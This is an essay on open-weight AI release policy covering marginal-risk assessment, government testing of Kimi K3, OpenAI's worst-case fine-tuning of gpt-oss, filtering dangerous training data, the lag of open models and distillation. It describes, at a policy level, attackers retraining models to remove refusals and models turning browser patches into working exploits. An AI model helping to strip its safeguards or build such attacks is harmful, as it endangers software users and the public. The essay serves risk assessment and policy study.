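Kapoor and colleagues thought that people on both sides were often asking the wrong question. An open model might explain how a dangerous virus spreads, but this matters little if an encyclopedia does too. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already make possible. Their assessment has six steps:

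1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models made the dangers worse, though the dangers could still be real.

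Using these steps, Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions for different threats. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for unskilled people to produce, and such images had already harmed many people. For software that searches for security flaws, they found that the marginal risk was low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new ones too, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models this way.

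The finding about security flaws now needs revising. It depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers and on more capable models not greatly changing the balance. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer could at least look for such requests. By October 2026, attackers were also using cheap open models.

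A comparison made on the day of release can therefore go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that users may later train a model in ways that weaken its safeguards further, and recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison. The developer cannot withdraw the weights after release, but it can respond to a new comparison by warning defenders and holding back its next model.

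Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their steps as a complete rule for release. The steps do not include weighing risks against benefits, and they do not cover unforeseen dangers. They also exclude scenarios in which AI systems take control, so a model could pass the test and still worsen the problem that concerned Bostrom most.

### Monitoring before restricting

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency compared three approaches to open weights and chose to monitor them while building the capacity to respond, rather than restrict or promote them.

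NTIA had little confidence in forecasts. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that even with perfect predictions of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult." NTIA recommended gathering and evaluating evidence, then acting if necessary, and kept restrictions on access as an option for later.

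For the models of 2024, monitoring releases without restricting them was probably the right choice, because there was little evidence that releasing weights added harm outside a few areas such as sexual images. However, if monitors discover a serious danger only after a release, a restriction can stop the next model but not the one people already have.

Kimi K3 shows another difficulty, which is that the American government has no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, even if tests go badly. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers examined its hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had done what NTIA recommended, and quickly. The model developed a complete attack in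 none of 41 tasks, while the models with the strongest hacking skills averaged about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Mozilla recounts that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

### When every release looks small

Marginal risk is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession, since both leave out whatever attackers would have had anyway.

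Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore what other developers publish, but a marginal-risk assessment takes into account what others have already published. A developer can easily stretch such an assessment to include what others are about to publish.

The invented example from the discussion of publishing findings shows why this matters. There, publication added 46.45 capable attackers. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each believes there is a probability *q* that the other will publish. Each then expects its own release to add only

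*46.45 × (1 − q)*

attackers. If *q* is 90%, that is about 4.6. Both may consider this acceptable and publish. Their two estimates come to about 9.3 attackers, but together they have added 46.45.

Small increases in risk can also add up over time, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned about papers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the same warning about open-weight models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's own study of an open release, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

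That seems the best way to reconcile the two approaches. A developer should count models that people have already downloaded, but be much slower to count a rival's expected release, since the rival may be waiting to see what the developer does. The developer also needs a limit on danger that does not rise whenever somebody else publishes.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI used both kinds of test before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers had often tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, but this shows little about what people can do with the model after retraining it. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release that version.

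Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing who could not build such a model from scratch. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this middle group gains the most from a release. They then compared the retrained model with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

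| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the extra training** | Large, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| **Compared with o3** | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
| **Compared with other open models** | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| **Main remaining weakness** | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Completed no simulated network attack without hints |

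In hacking, the model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. The company then published the weights.

This is much better evidence than a refusal test, although OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. But a more determined attacker might have found better training material. The hacking results are also from 2025. Closed models have become much better at hacking since then, and open models tend to follow within months.

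### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things. This safeguard could last longer than teaching the model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals would still have to supply the missing knowledge.

The best evidence in favour comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering text related to biological weapons from the training data. The models knew much less about the subject, with no detectable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the subject using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This resistance was more than ten times what earlier methods had achieved. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for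 example through a search tool.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose data had not been cut. Half of a large collection may still be enough for a model to learn from.

Moonshot tried the approach on hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It removed cyberattack material from two stages of training and compared the result with a version trained with that material left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws.

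| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge because it depends so much on general programming skill. Maier notes that this ability had grown along with Moonshot's general training. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker might end up with a model that programs poorly.

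Moonshot did not report what happens when someone trains the released model on hacking again, so the test does not show how long the reduction would last. A worst-case study like OpenAI's would be the obvious next step.

Moonshot justified the release of K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. It did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro was less dangerous than DeepSeek's model, so its marginal risk was low. But DeepSeek could use the same argument about its next model after a rival releases a stronger one.

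### How far behind are open models?

Bostrom predicted that sharing science and code would narrow the leader's margin over its rivals. One test of this is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. Estimates differ with the date and the skills that researchers compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model to the first public closed model that had reached its score on an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 tests, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones.

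| Source | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, secret questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best Chinese open model | 93 days |
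| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |

The larger gap on secret questions suggests that public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because some developers train on similar questions. The true gap is also wider than Raschka's figures if closed laboratories have better unreleased models.

A restriction on one closed model can quickly lose much of its effect. Less than five months after the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index of general ability. Kimi may still be weaker at hacking, which was the government's concern.

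But the gap has not closed. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed laboratories keep producing models that can do more valuable work. Open models then make that work cheaper.

### Has openness made the race closer?

The race is close, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to openness. It has stayed close even though the leading American laboratories have published less about their methods since 2023. On the index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the top four models were all closed and the next four were open, so the leader's nearest rivals were other companies that kept their weights private.

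Open weights increase the number of capable groups behind the leaders. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

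Most of these companies are customers rather than competitors in a race to superintelligence. A delivery company that uses a Chinese model does not bring superintelligence much closer. It may even slow the leading developers slightly, because they lose income that would have paid for research. Bostrom described the same trade-off for new ideas.

The political effect may be greater. The committee chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, but Ergo was about three months behind its best Chinese rival. Governments that see open models as a contest between countries have a reason to support more developers and push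 them to work faster, which would create the close race that Bostrom feared.

### Copying through the front door

The abilities of closed models also spread. A developer can collect a stronger model's answers through an ordinary service, without seeing the weights, and train its own model on them. This practice, called distillation, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

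In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

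Nobody outside the companies can easily settle this, and each side has an interest in its own answer. The joint test of Kimi K3 provides limited evidence. When its weights came out, the model was about three months behind the leaders in general ability but far behind in hacking. The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation explains the difference. Through distillation, a model can learn only from the answers a stronger model gives, and closed models often refuse to help with attacks. But K3.1 Pro's much higher score three months later suggests that a developer can make up much of the difference with its own training.

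Distillation somewhat weakens the case for structured access, because even if a company keeps its weights private, others can acquire part of what its model has learned by training on its outputs. It also makes Bostrom's prediction harder to test. He was mainly discussing the release of code and scientific ideas, but distillation requires only that a company sell access to its model. Some of the closeness between competitors that he feared would therefore exist even if nobody published anything.

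### How long could a leader pause?

Raschka puts the best open model 93 days behind the best closed model, which is almost exactly the three-month lead that was too short for the safety work in Bostrom's example. But a laboratory that paused alone would probably be overtaken by another closed laboratory well before an open model caught up.

Open weights would matter more if the leading closed laboratories agreed to pause together. At their recent pace, open developers would match the leaders' public models in about three or four months, or perhaps six or seven for hacking ability. Matching the leaders' best private models would take longer, by however long the leaders had kept them private. After that, the pause would hold only if the open developers joined it or governments could limit their supply of chips.

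The pause could last longer if open developers depend heavily on distillation, since they would soon run out of answers from stronger models to learn from. A laboratory that wanted time for safety work could then gain more by keeping its newest model off the market than by keeping only the weights secret. But it would lose the income from that model, and its customers and outside safety researchers would have to wait to use it.
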